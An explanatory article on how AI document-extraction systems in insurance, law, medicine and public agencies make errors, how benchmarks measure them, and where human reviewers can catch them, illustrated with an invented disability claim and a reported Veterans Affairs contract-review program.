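# Human oversight of automated document extraction in insurance, law and medicine

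## What document extraction is and who relies on it

Document extraction converts a document's content into named data values, such as a date of injury, a diagnosis code or a policy limit, that software or people then use. The document may be a claim form, a hospital record, a contract or a court filing, and it often arrives as a scan or a phone photograph. Insurers, law firms, hospitals and public agencies long did this work by hand, but they now give a growing part of it to AI models. A person's benefit, treatment or legal position can depend on whether the model extracted the data correctly and whether anyone checked it.

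A *field* is one value to extract, and a *schema* lists the fields with the type and meaning of each. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company that sells the extraction tool LlamaExtract, defines the task as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data and evidence. The same schema applies to every document of its type, whatever the layout, and a field with no answer in the document must come back empty ("null"). The evidence, called *grounding*, links each value to the place in the document it came from. Many systems start by using *optical character recognition* (OCR) to turn an image of a page into text. A *vision-language model* takes the page image as well as text and can return the field values directly.

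### One claim, forty fields

Take an invented case. Paul Brandt, a warehouse worker, hurts his back lifting a pallet on 3 March 2026 and works his last day on 5 March. He claims on a disability policy that replaces part of his wages. His insurer receives three documents: a two-page claim form that he completed by hand and scanned, a three-page discharge summary from the hospital, and the policy schedule, the page that sets out what his particular policy pays. The insurer's schema has 40 fields. Eighteen draw on the claim form, 13 on the discharge summary and nine on the schedule. Six of them look like this:

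| Field | Type | Value | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day worked | date | 5 March 2026 | Claim form, page 1, handwritten |
| Expected return to work | date | null | (Brandt left the box blank) |
| Main diagnosis | text | Herniated lumbar disc | Discharge summary, page 1 |
| Earlier treatment of the back | month | October 2024 | Discharge summary, page 3, under "past history" |
| Monthly benefit | amount | $3,200 | Policy schedule |
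| Waiting period | days | 90 | Policy schedule |

Some of this is easy, but the dates are harder because the discharge summary has its own dates for admission (6 March), operation (7 March) and discharge (10 March), all in the same format as the ones on the form. The most important value may be in an easily missed line on the last page of the discharge summary, about physiotherapy in October 2024. That line could decide the claim, because Brandt's policy took effect on 1 July 2025 and excludes conditions treated in the twelve months before that.

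### Reading, summarising, predicting, deciding

A person with the three documents could confirm everything in that table in a few minutes. This distinguishes extraction from summarising, predicting and deciding, which the same product may also do. A summary of Brandt's hospital stay leaves things out by design, so a missing fact is not necessarily an error. A prediction of when he will return to work can't be checked against the documents, because none of them contains that date. A decision applies rules or judgement to the extracted values. For example, if the waiting period runs from 6 March, his first day off work, payments start on 4 June, a date that appears in none of the documents.

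In practice the boundaries between facts, forecasts and advice blur, mostly because all three can fill the same kind of field. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), funded by a US society of insurance actuaries, describes a prototype with a list of 36 variables to "extract" from injury claims. Among these, total medical costs are a fact to look up, litigation risk and days to closure are forecasts, and the recommended reserve, the money an insurer should set aside for the claim, is advice.

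The difference matters for oversight because reviewers can compare a value with its source only if it has one. They can look for Brandt's diagnosis on the page, but not for his litigation risk. *LLMs for unstructured claims data* (Lieberthal, 2026) reports that two clinicians who scored the prototype's output on synthetic claims from one to five differed by two points or more on 38 of 200 items. That much disagreement would be expected if many items are matters of opinion, though a loose scoring scale could also cause some of it.

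Lieberthal's slides also include a case that falls in between. The tool found the job title "Administrative Assistant" in a claim file and returned "office professional" as the industry risk category. It read the job title in the file but inferred the industry from that title, and the inference is fairly weak because roofing firms employ administrative assistants too.

Whoever writes the schema can turn an extraction task into a judgment without noticing. A model can fill in a field called "earlier treatment of the back" by reading the documents. If the insurer renames the field "pre-existing condition, yes or no", the model has to judge whether physiotherapy for back pain and a herniated disc count as the same condition under the policy's wording. That judgment is a claims examiner's job, but on the form it looks like any other field.

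### Who uses extraction, and whose reading it replaces

In insurance, the most direct use of document extraction is claims intake. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding*, describe the system at their own company, Fullerton Health, which handles health claims in nine Asia-Pacific markets. A claimant uploads documents through a phone app. The software identifies each document's type, picks the schema for that type (such as provider, date and total amount for an invoice) and fills in the claim form. It processes tens of thousands of claims a week from Singapore and Vietnam.

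Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, need application forms and doctors' reports read in much the same way. Staff who handle *prior authorization*, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it, also need this kind of reading because approval depends largely on the records the doctor sends. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists uses that US health insurers reported to regulators, including automated data entry for prior authorization requests, checks on whether medical records are complete, and extraction from scanned clinical documents.

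Lawyers use document extraction mainly for disclosure review and contract review. In disclosure review (discovery, in the United States), each side in a lawsuit searches its own files for documents it must hand to the other. The schema may have only two fields per document, whether it is relevant and whether it is privileged, and both call for judgement as well as reading. Contract review is more like Brandt's claim. For example, the buyer of a company with several hundred leases wants the expiry date and rent from each one, plus any clause that lets the landlord end the lease when the company changes hands.

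Hospitals and clinics rely on *chart abstraction*, which means reading a patient's record to fill in a registry, a research database or a billing form. Coding is a special case in which a coder turns the record into the standard codes that insurers base payments on. Doctors' practices also regularly receive letters from hospitals and specialists, and someone has to find the new diagnosis or changed dose in each letter and enter it in the patient's record.

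Until recently a person read all these pages, because there was often no other dependable way to extract the values. Adjusters and claims clerks keyed in claim files, paralegals and junior lawyers went through disclosure and contracts, and abstractors and coders read charts. Lieberthal and colleagues describe the manual coding of claim records as slow and inconsistent from one reviewer to the next. But people had to read each value to record it, so someone saw every value at least once. When a model does the first reading, people in the same occupations check its output, and their employer can choose how much of it they see.

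### How common it is

Surveys give only a rough picture of who relies on document extraction, because most cover "AI" in general and few separate extraction from other uses. The closest is a survey by the European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), which covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. It found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-office tools made up 64% of the reported uses, a group that includes data extraction from invoices and medical reports but also email drafting and coding assistants. A further 23% of insurers plan to adopt generative AI within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

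The figure is higher for American health insurers. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 84% of the 93 companies that answered the state regulators' survey use AI or machine learning. This figure is less informative, though, because the regulators counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, as AI. The data on prior authorization are more useful. Of the 76 companies that sell individual major medical plans, Humphreys counted 52 using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests for those plans, nine to deny them, and 20 for other purposes, including extraction from scanned records. These counts combine use with exploration, and by Humphreys's figures only 29% of prior authorization models were in production, the lowest share of the ten business areas in the survey.

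A 2026 American Medical Association poll found that 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The same share used it to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. Nearly 1,700 physicians responded, Fierce Healthcare reported. A market research firm polled 120 health systems and found that 36% had AI coding tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. ASTP (2025), a data brief from the federal health-technology office, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models, which perform a different task. None of these surveys covers law firms or courts.

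Public agencies handle some of the largest volumes of documents. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, says the VA plans to use AI to gather and structure the medical data behind such claims. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes a Social Security Administration tool that turns the clinical text in disability applicants' health records into data for the staff who judge the applications.

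### Where the human stands

There are three places to put a person between the extracted values and their consequences.

The person can check every value, which for Brandt's claim means comparing all 40 fields with the three documents. Fullerton's app lets the claimant do this by showing the completed form for correction before submission. But the claimant is an awkward choice of checker. Cheng and colleagues themselves observe that users often do not know the structure and terminology of documents such as discharge summaries. Brandt knows his last day of work better than anyone at the insurer, but he is much less likely to notice a wrong diagnosis, and he has little reason to correct an error in his favour.

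The person can instead check only the values that software selects, usually by confidence score. Fullerton's system uses such scores to flag doubtful results. Brandt's insurer might show a clerk the eight values with the lowest scores and accept the other 32 unchecked. Whether this works depends on how many of the errors are among the eight.

In some systems, a person makes only the final decision. The War Horse reported that at the VA, a system called Automated Decision Support sorts through the evidence in a veteran's file and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor who decides the disability rating.

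In this last arrangement, a trained person sees the case before anything happens, but they check the extraction only if they open the source documents. Suppose the model misses the line about physiotherapy and returns null for earlier treatment. The examiner sees an empty field, exactly as they would for a claimant who had never had back trouble. They apply the policy correctly to the record and approve a claim that the exclusion may have barred. More skill or care in deciding would not help, because the record contains no sign of the error.

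An examiner can spot some errors from the record alone. If it gave Brandt's last day of work as 15 March, nine days after his admission to hospital, a good examiner would go back to the form. But a plausible wrong value may not conflict with anything else in the record. Grounding makes values easier to check, because one click can bring up the right line on the right page. It does little for the missing physiotherapy, because a null has no corresponding place on the page.

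Using extracted values without any person checking them is usually called *straight-through processing*. As the term suggests, some of these processes run without people. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes one that handles claims from veterans' survivors. The system extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets them all, the system grants the benefit and produces the letter with no human involvement. Claims it cannot grant go to staff. The system granted an estimated 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024.

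By the same definition, though, Brandt's 40 values also go straight through if the examiner decides his claim without opening the documents. Figures on automated decisions are therefore weak evidence of how much extracted data anyone checks. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported fully autonomous decision-making in only 2% of their AI uses. In the other 98%, people could still be involved in decisions without comparing any extracted value with its page.

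A VA technology official, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", U.S. Medicine reported. His statement is compatible with the inspector general's findings because those concern survivors' claims after a death. It also doesn't establish whether the employee read the medical record or only the summary sheet.

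## How a page becomes data, and the errors made on the way

Software takes about six steps to turn Brandt's three documents into the 40 values an examiner sees. It captures each page as an image, reads the characters, works out the layout, matches the content to the schema, converts dates and amounts to a standard form, and merges what it found on different pages. Some products use a separate program for each step. A vision-language model can do most of the steps in one call, but it makes many of the same errors. An early error usually lasts to the end, because later steps work from the output of earlier ones and rarely go back to the page.

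Extraction errors include *omissions*, which leave out something the document says, and *commissions*, which record something wrong or invented. A reviewer can find a commission by comparing the recorded value with the page, but to find an omission they have to read the page and look for things missing from the record.

### Capture and reading

A scanner or phone first has to produce a legible image of every page. If the hospital's scanner pulls the last two sheets of the discharge summary through together, page 3 never becomes an image, and the line about physiotherapy is lost before any model runs. Smaller defects usually do less damage. For its study *Introducing BenchBench*, Reducto, which sells document-reading software, ran eight such products on pages from 12 public benchmarks, then on the same pages tilted by two to four degrees. The median score fell by only 2.2%, but the top product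 changed on six of the 12 benchmarks. A lead of a point or two on a published ranking is therefore weak evidence that one product is better.

OCR then finds the lines of text and converts the shapes on them into characters. It typically confuses shapes that look alike, so Brandt's handwritten 5 March may become 6 March, and a faint $3,200 may become $8,200.

Handwriting makes this worse. Cheng and colleagues at Fullerton Health found that their system often misread handwritten entries on Vietnamese claim forms with dotted lines, especially the claim amount. The system combines OCR with a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In results published in January 2026, it got 87% of fields right on documents from Singapore and 75% on documents from Vietnam. The 4,200 documents came from real health claims, so these figures are a better guide to a case like Brandt's than most benchmark scores.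 At 75%, about ten of his 40 values would be wrong.

### Layout, tables and checkboxes

Correctly read characters are of little use until the software links the ones that belong together. Suppose Brandt's policy schedule has a column for each policy year, with a monthly benefit of $3,200 from July 2025 and $3,300 from July 2026. If OCR flattens the table into a stream of words and numbers, the model can match an amount to the wrong year, and either amount would look reasonable to the examiner.

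In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) tested several ways of reading tables on a public-sector task. They took 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme and had models list every computer science or mathematics course with its grade and credits. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). *Precision* (P) is the share of returned items that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of expected items that the system returned correctly. A system gets a high F1 only if both are high.

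The largest version of the language model Qwen3 reached an F1 of 0.509 with text from the OCR program MinerU, but only 0.112 with text from EasyOCR on the same transcripts. Schubert and Bießmann attribute most of the gap to layout, since MinerU keeps table rows and cells together and EasyOCR does not. Layout is probably only part of the explanation, because a third program that also marks up tables, PP-StructureV3, led to a score of only 0.179.

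The best vision-language model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL, also scored 0.509, and only four of the 35 set-ups scored above 0.5. The results date from August 2026, but the study covered only open models, which an agency can run on its own machines, and none of them was newer than 2025. The scoring was also strict, counting a course only if all four of its values matched exactly. One misread grade made the whole row wrong, and an answer in the wrong format counted as a complete failure. With an F1 of 0.509, an admissions office would have to correct or add about half of the rows, though this doesn't mean that half of the individual values were wrong.

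Checkboxes depend even more on layout, because the software has to match each tick to the right label. If Brandt's form asks whether the injury happened at work, and the boxes for yes and no are a few millimetres apart, the software could match the tick to the wrong answer. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), a study of how vision-language models handle checkboxes, found that the models matched boxes to the wrong text, relied on the wording instead of the mark, and included unticked items.

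In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 insurance application forms with 36 fields each. The researchers work at the insurer John Hancock, but the forms were synthetic. GPT-4.1, a general model from April 2025, got 93.4% of the text fields right but only 47.6% of the checkbox fields, about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no box. SmolVLM-500M, a far smaller open model that they had trained on 4,000 similar forms, got 92.9% of the text fields and 98.7% of the checkboxes right. Over all fields, GPT-4.1 scored 76.8% and the small model 89.5%, and almost all of the difference came from nine checkboxes on each form.

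Part of the small model's advantage may come from having been trained on the form, which GPT-4.1 was not. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and newer ones probably do better. In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 95.1% on dense forms in ExtractBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Many of those forms contain checkboxes, though the score doesn't separate them from the other fields.

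### Matching content to the schema

Even when the model has read the characters and layout correctly, it still has to select which of several candidates belongs in a field. Brandt's documents contain five dates between 3 and 10 March 2026, and only one of them is his last day of work. Fullerton's system sometimes returns the wrong date when a document shows both a visit date and a treatment date.

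Patel and colleagues tested five commercial systems on a separate set of 750 synthetic bank cheques. The date was the hardest of four fields for four of the systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, because it tended to list every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Five changes to the prompt, including an explicit date format, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%.

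Training on examples helped more, but it introduced a new error. A tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an F1 of 0.957 on dates, but every cheque in its training data was from 2024. When the researchers gave it 400 cheques from another source, it returned "06/05/2024" for all of them. An insurer that redesigns its claim form, or starts to receive another hospital's summaries, could run into the same problem even if the model stays the same.

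Misreading a small word can also reverse a value. Suppose the past history in Brandt's discharge summary reads "No previous back surgery. Physiotherapy for low back pain, October 2024." A model might miss the "No" and record earlier surgery, or apply "No previous" to the whole passage and return null for earlier treatment.

Blank fields usually produce errors of commission. Brandt left the expected return-to-work date blank, so the correct value is null, but a model might return 10 March, the day he left hospital, or a date that appears nowhere on the form. In 2026 Nanonets, which sells extraction software, compared models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, on handwritten forms. All of them scored between 80% and 84%, and their consistent failure was to fill in names, dates and statuses that were blank on the form.

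Zhang and colleagues give an example from health insurance, a remittance advice listing the claims that Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, has approved, denied or suspended. GPT-5.4 Nano returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the patient's name. It also gave the allowed amount on the second claim as $716, the amount on the first claim, instead of $696. Datalab, a specialised product, copied the status of each claim into a blank field meant for something else. Few reviewers would notice the $716 error without going back to the page, though most would notice a patient called "RECIPIENT NAME".

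### Normalising and merging

Databases need dates and amounts in a single format, so the software normalises them, converting "5 March 2026" and "3/5/26" to the same string. If the software expects the day first, it will turn the American version into 3 May. Mantle's *AWE Benchmark*, which tests models on synthetic investment documents, has separate categories for several errors of this kind, including rounding errors, wrong signs, dates within three days of the right one, and amounts that are wrong by a power of ten. Power-of-ten errors happen when a model overlooks that a table is in thousands. An examiner would question a benefit of $32,000 a month, but would probably miss a last day of work that is one day out.

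Normalising can also hide an earlier error. Fullerton's system compares each hospital name with a list of known hospitals and replaces doubtful names with the closest match. This fixes many inconsistent spellings. But if the model garbles a name badly enough, the closest match may be a different hospital, and the record will then show a correctly spelled name with no trace of the error.

The last step is to merge what the software found on different pages and in different documents. If the discharge summary mentions that Brandt has been off work since his injury on 3 March, the software may now have two possible dates for his last day of work. If the schema keeps only one, the examiner never learns that the documents disagree.

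A model may also leave out the end of a long list. A hospital bill may run to hundreds of lines over many pages, and the model may extract the first part correctly and then stop. Every extracted line is right, so nothing looks wrong until someone compares the number of lines or the total with the bill.

### Scores on short and long documents

ExtractBench shows how large this last problem can be. Zhang and colleagues ran 14 systems in June and July 2026 on 370 documents of 67 types, 4,869 pages in all. They work for the company behind LlamaExtract, which came first. They compared each returned value with an expected one, allowing almost no approximate matches, and averaged F1 over the documents. Six of the systems scored as follows (all figures are F1, in per cent):

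| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Word-level grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 43.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

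Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, scored 87.9% on short documents but 27.9% on long ones. Most of what it returned on the long ones was right (83.7% precision), but it left out roughly three-quarters of what it should have returned (26.5% recall). On tables of more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to limits on how much context a model can handle at once. Most systems can't process a long document in a single pass, and those that can't work through it in parts stop early. Coding agents can go back to the document several times.

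A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but LlamaExtract isn't the only evidence that specialised tools cope with length, since Reducto, a competitor, also stayed above 90% on long documents. The exact figures for long documents are less certain, because only 20 of the 370 documents had more than 50 pages. LlamaExtract's overall lead over Codex, 95.6% against 93.6%, is small enough that another choice of documents might reverse it.

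The researchers produced the benchmark's expected values, its *reference standard*, in three ways. For long lists, they chose the values first and generated the document from them, so the answers are exact. For 169 scanned forms and tax documents, a person checked every field. For the other real documents, they ran several extraction systems and accepted any value on which all of them agreed, then used coding agents and human reviewers to settle the disagreements. This third method is the weakest, because a mistake that every system makes becomes the expected value, and any system that repeats it is marked correct.

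Few of the documents resemble those in a disability claim. Only 15 came from healthcare, and those were payment statements and logs of clinical events. The ten legal documents were mainly bankruptcy filings and lists of creditors or sanctioned parties. The best score on short documents still gives a rough idea of what to expect. If 3.4% of Brandt's 40 values were wrong, that would be one or two errors. Even when the score per field is high, many documents can still contain an error. In the cheque test, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.928 but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques.

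Some low scores reflect failures that an insurer would spot immediately. Gemini returned nothing for 43 of the 370 documents, nearly always because the schema, the document or the answer was too large, and each empty result scored zero. Empty results are less dangerous than a list that stops two-thirds of the way down, because somebody will have to deal with them.

ExtractBench also scored grounding, giving credit for a value only if it was correct and the system drew a box around the right words on the page. LlamaExtract again came first, but its F1 was only 46.4%. It scored 84.9% for naming the right page. The general models and coding agents scored zero because they return no locations by default.

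The 46.4% probably understates how useful the boxes are to a person. A box counted only if its overlap with the correct one was at least half of the total area the two covered together. A highlight over a whole line of the discharge summary would fail that test if the correct box held only one word, but it would still show a reviewer where to look. It would help less in a dense table, where neighbouring figures look much the same.

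The few results for models released since July 2026 are good. RISE, a benchmark suite from the University of Basel, includes German-language duty rosters for nursing staff, which are tables with both print and handwriting. In runs from late 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.0 in one run and 1.4 in another during the same week. The low score is more likely due to a failed run than to the model misreading almost every shift, but it is still a reason not to trust a single test run, even of a strong model. Rosters are short and regular compared with a claim file, so these results don't establish how well the models handle long lists or blank fields.

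### Why wrong values look right

Older OCR programs choose each character mainly by its shape. When the image is poor, they may turn "Herniated lumbar disc" into "Hern1ated 1umbar dlsc", an error anyone who glances at the record can see. A vision-language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends both on the image and on which words usually go together. When the image is unclear, the usual wording has more influence, and the model might write "Herniated cervical disc", a real diagnosis in a different part of the spine.

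In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcription systems correct misspellings instead of copying them. They had 15 systems transcribe synthetic but perfectly legible pages containing deliberate misspellings. When the older programs Tesseract and docTR got a scrambled English word wrong, they never produced the correctly spelled original. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 24% of its errors on scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for OCR, did so in 59%. GPT-5.4-mini got only 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong, so it silently corrected fewer than one in a hundred. Gemini 3 Flash never silently corrected a scrambled word, which suggests that vision-language models need not have this fault.

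The misspellings also caused errors elsewhere on the page. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.7% on clean pages to 2.5% on pages with scrambled words, and Qwen3-VL-4B's rose about sevenfold. If real smudges and typing errors have the same effect, a reviewer who checks only the smudged or mistyped fields will miss some of the resulting errors.

Lee and colleagues also examined Qwen3-VL-4B's internals to see why it rewrote words. The model gave more attention to altered words than to normal ones, so it hadn't overlooked them. It rewrote a misspelled word, hiding the error, only when its internal representation of the misspelling stayed close to that of the real word, and it never rewrote strings of random letters.

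Errors on real documents can be worse. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, transcribed 175 microfilmed pages from the period of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The new models did much better on the usual measure, the share of characters transcribed wrongly. Qwen 3.6 got 1.7% wrong on the median page, against 11.9% for Tesseract. But vision-language models also added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, often where the page was clearly legible. Where nothing was readable, most of them wrote plausible words, although they were instructed to mark such text as illegible. A wrong name changes only a few characters, so these errors barely affect the score. Insurance scans are usually cleaner than old microfilm, which should make invented text rarer, but cleaner scans may not prevent the substitutions, since those often occurred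 in legible text.

Training can reduce the guessing. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tested models on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur and hidden text. A small model trained to recognise unreliable text beat GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, by about 28 percentage points.

The contrast with older OCR is weaker for numbers. If an old program read $3,200 as $8,200, the error looked as plausible as it would from a new model. Claims reviewers have always had to check amounts and dates against the page, and now they need to check names, diagnoses and descriptions too.

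This makes the reviewer's job slower and duller. Reviewers could skim a garbled record and stop at whatever looked wrong, but when the text is fluent they have to check every value against the page. Because the models make fewer errors, nearly every check confirms a correct value. Confidence scores might narrow the search, but Gardella and colleagues leave open whether models are measurably less certain when they invent something. At ten seconds a value, checking Brandt's 40 fields would take about seven minutes. Checking the 1,457 values in one ExtractBench document, a 17-page list of the parties in a bankruptcy, would take about four hours.

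## How a misread value becomes a wrong decision

Checking every value in a long document costs more than most organisations will pay, so some wrong values reach the person or program that makes the decision. Most do no harm because the decision doesn't depend on them, but a few cause a claim to be wrongly paid or refused.

### Errors per field and errors per file

Suppose a system reads each of Brandt's 40 fields correctly 99% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About one file in three therefore contains an error, although the average is only 0.4 errors per file. About 27% of files have exactly one wrong value, and 6% have more. For 99% of files to be free of errors, the system could misread only about one field in 4,000.

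A decision rarely depends on all 40 values. Whether the insurer pays Brandt, and how much, depends mainly on six: the date his policy started, his diagnosis, any earlier treatment, his last day of work, the waiting period and the monthly benefit. On the same assumptions, errors reach those six fields much less often:

| Accuracy per field | Files with no error in 40 fields | Files with an error in the six deciding fields |
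|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 67% | 6% |
| 96.6% | 25% | 19% |
| 87% | 0.4% | 57% |
| 75% | 1 in 100,000 | 82% |

The 96.6% row is close to the best ExtractBench score on short documents, if one treats that F1 score as an accuracy rate. The last two rows use Fullerton's results for Singapore and Vietnam. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year and 99% accuracy would have about 3,300 files with an error, including about 590 with an error in a deciding field. The 590 figure is probably too low, because the deciding fields include several dates, which are among the harder things to extract.

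The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a poor scan can spoil many fields in one file and leave the next untouched. If one file in ten is a bad fax on which the system gets 10% of the fields wrong, and the other nine are perfect, accuracy per field is still 99%, but about 90% of files are free of error instead of the 67% expected if errors were independent. An insurer that wants to know how many claimants its errors affect has to count the files with errors, since the same accuracy per field is compatible with either figure. Clustered errors are also easier to find, because an examiner who notices one has a reason to check the rest of the file.

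### Rules that turn on one value

An error in a deciding field may still leave the decision unchanged. Brandt's physiotherapy in October 2024 fell within his policy's twelve-month exclusion period. If the model returns November 2024, the date is wrong but still falls within that period. If it returns October 2023, that date falls outside it, and the insurer pays a claim it may not owe. An accuracy score counts these two errors equally.

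An error changes the result of a cut-off rule only if the true value and the recorded value fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Claims near the cut-off are therefore much more likely to be wrongly decided because of a misread value. For example, misreading the date of injury by one day could cause an insurer to reject a claim from someone hurt on the day their cover began, but it would change the result of almost no other claims.

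A wrong policy start date is especially dangerous. If the model takes the date from the schedule's July 2026 column, Brandt's March 2026 injury appears to predate the policy, and any rule that compares the two dates will refuse the claim, even if the other 39 values are right.

Brandt would probably contest that refusal, because he knows he had cover in March. He has no such reason to report that the insurer has the wrong year for his physiotherapy. Complaints therefore reveal wrong refusals more often than wrong payments, and an insurer that judges its extraction by the number of complaints will miss much of what it overpays. Automation can add to this imbalance. In the VA's system for survivors' claims, staff see only the claims that the software can't grant, so they don't check for misreadings that produced a grant.

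Amounts, by contrast, have no cut-off, so nearly every error changes the payment at least a little. Misreading a monthly benefit of $3,200 as $3,300 costs the insurer $100 a month, and misreading it as $8,200 costs $5,000 a month. If the model gets Brandt's last day of work wrong by one day, his payments start a day early or late, a difference of about $107.

### Missing facts

A null in the record can mean that the document does not contain the information, that the model missed it, or that the scanner never captured the page. Software that applies a rule to the null usually treats the information as absent from the document, whatever the cause.

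Who benefits from an omission depends on who has the burden of proof. When the model misses Brandt's physiotherapy, he benefits, because the insurer needs evidence of earlier treatment to apply its exclusion. If he instead asked a health insurer to approve a back operation that it covers only after physiotherapy has failed, the same omission would lead it to refuse. In prior authorization, the patient's side usually has to supply the proof, so omissions tend to hurt patients.

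Omissions can also last a long time, because nothing happens that would prompt anyone to ask. In an English case that did not involve AI, some GP practices did not complete the registration of new patients, so the patients' details never reached the systems that send invitations to cancer and aneurysm screening. NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025), a notice to practices, gives the number of people affected as 5,261. The fault went back to 2008, according to Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025).

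The problem came to light when a few people who were due for screening but had not been invited contacted NHS England. *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025), a government notice, stated that everyone affected would then receive a letter. The practices could have spotted the problem earlier, since the incomplete registrations had been returned to some of them for more information. Patients were less able to notice it, because someone who has never been invited may not know that an invitation was due.

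### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025, a missing fact counted against whole contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had software engineer Sahil Lavingia write a program to find contracts the VA could cancel. He finished a first version on his second day in the job. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

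The program used older OpenAI models in two passes. The first pass extracted the contract number, total value and other details. The second judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could do without. On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, roughly 2,500 words.

The model put around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that such errors occurred because the program sometimes gave the model an outdated version of the contract, and because the model sometimes picked an unrelated number from the page. Extracting these values was unnecessary, because a public database of federal spending already held the correct ones.

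The wrong amounts may have had little effect on which contracts the program flagged. Nearly all of the model's explanations contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third included the argument that the VA's own staff could do the work. Lavingia's instructions did refer to whether a price was reasonable, so the amounts could have had some effect.

The missing facts are easier to link to a decision. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field but still flagged it, on the grounds that it was "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures". The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices. Someone should have checked the document when the record came back blank, but the program treated the blank record as a description of an unimportant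 contract.

VA staff who knew the contracts could have noticed both kinds of error. Anyone who sorted the list by value could also have spotted the wrong amounts, since a thousand contracts at exactly $34 million can't be right. Someone reviewing one contract at a time would have seen only one large amount, which is not unusual for a hospital system.

Accounts differ on how much checking took place. Lavingia told ProPublica that VA employees reviewed the list before anyone cancelled a contract, and that they corrected the wrong amounts. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff carried out several reviews before each decision. But VA employees described an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, in which they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An internal email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters. ProPublica's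 evidence doesn't settle whether the later reviews were similar, but if they were, they would have been a poor check on the program's errors.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One covered maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in research on cancer treatments. Officials may have had other reasons for the cancellations, so the program did not necessarily cause them.

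Apart from the corrected amounts, there is little sign that anyone fixed the errors. ProPublica reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. It also reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than were on the VA's own lists, and that those lists contained significant errors. Without a reliable list of cancellations, outsiders can't work out how many resulted from the program's mistakes.

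### Errors that add up

Adding up the VA amounts would have given about $37 billion from those 1,100 entries alone. Many organisations add up extracted values. Insurers total the expected cost of their open claims to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and disease registries count patients to estimate how common a condition is. An error in such a total may not affect any single claim or patient, so claimants and patients are unlikely to report it.

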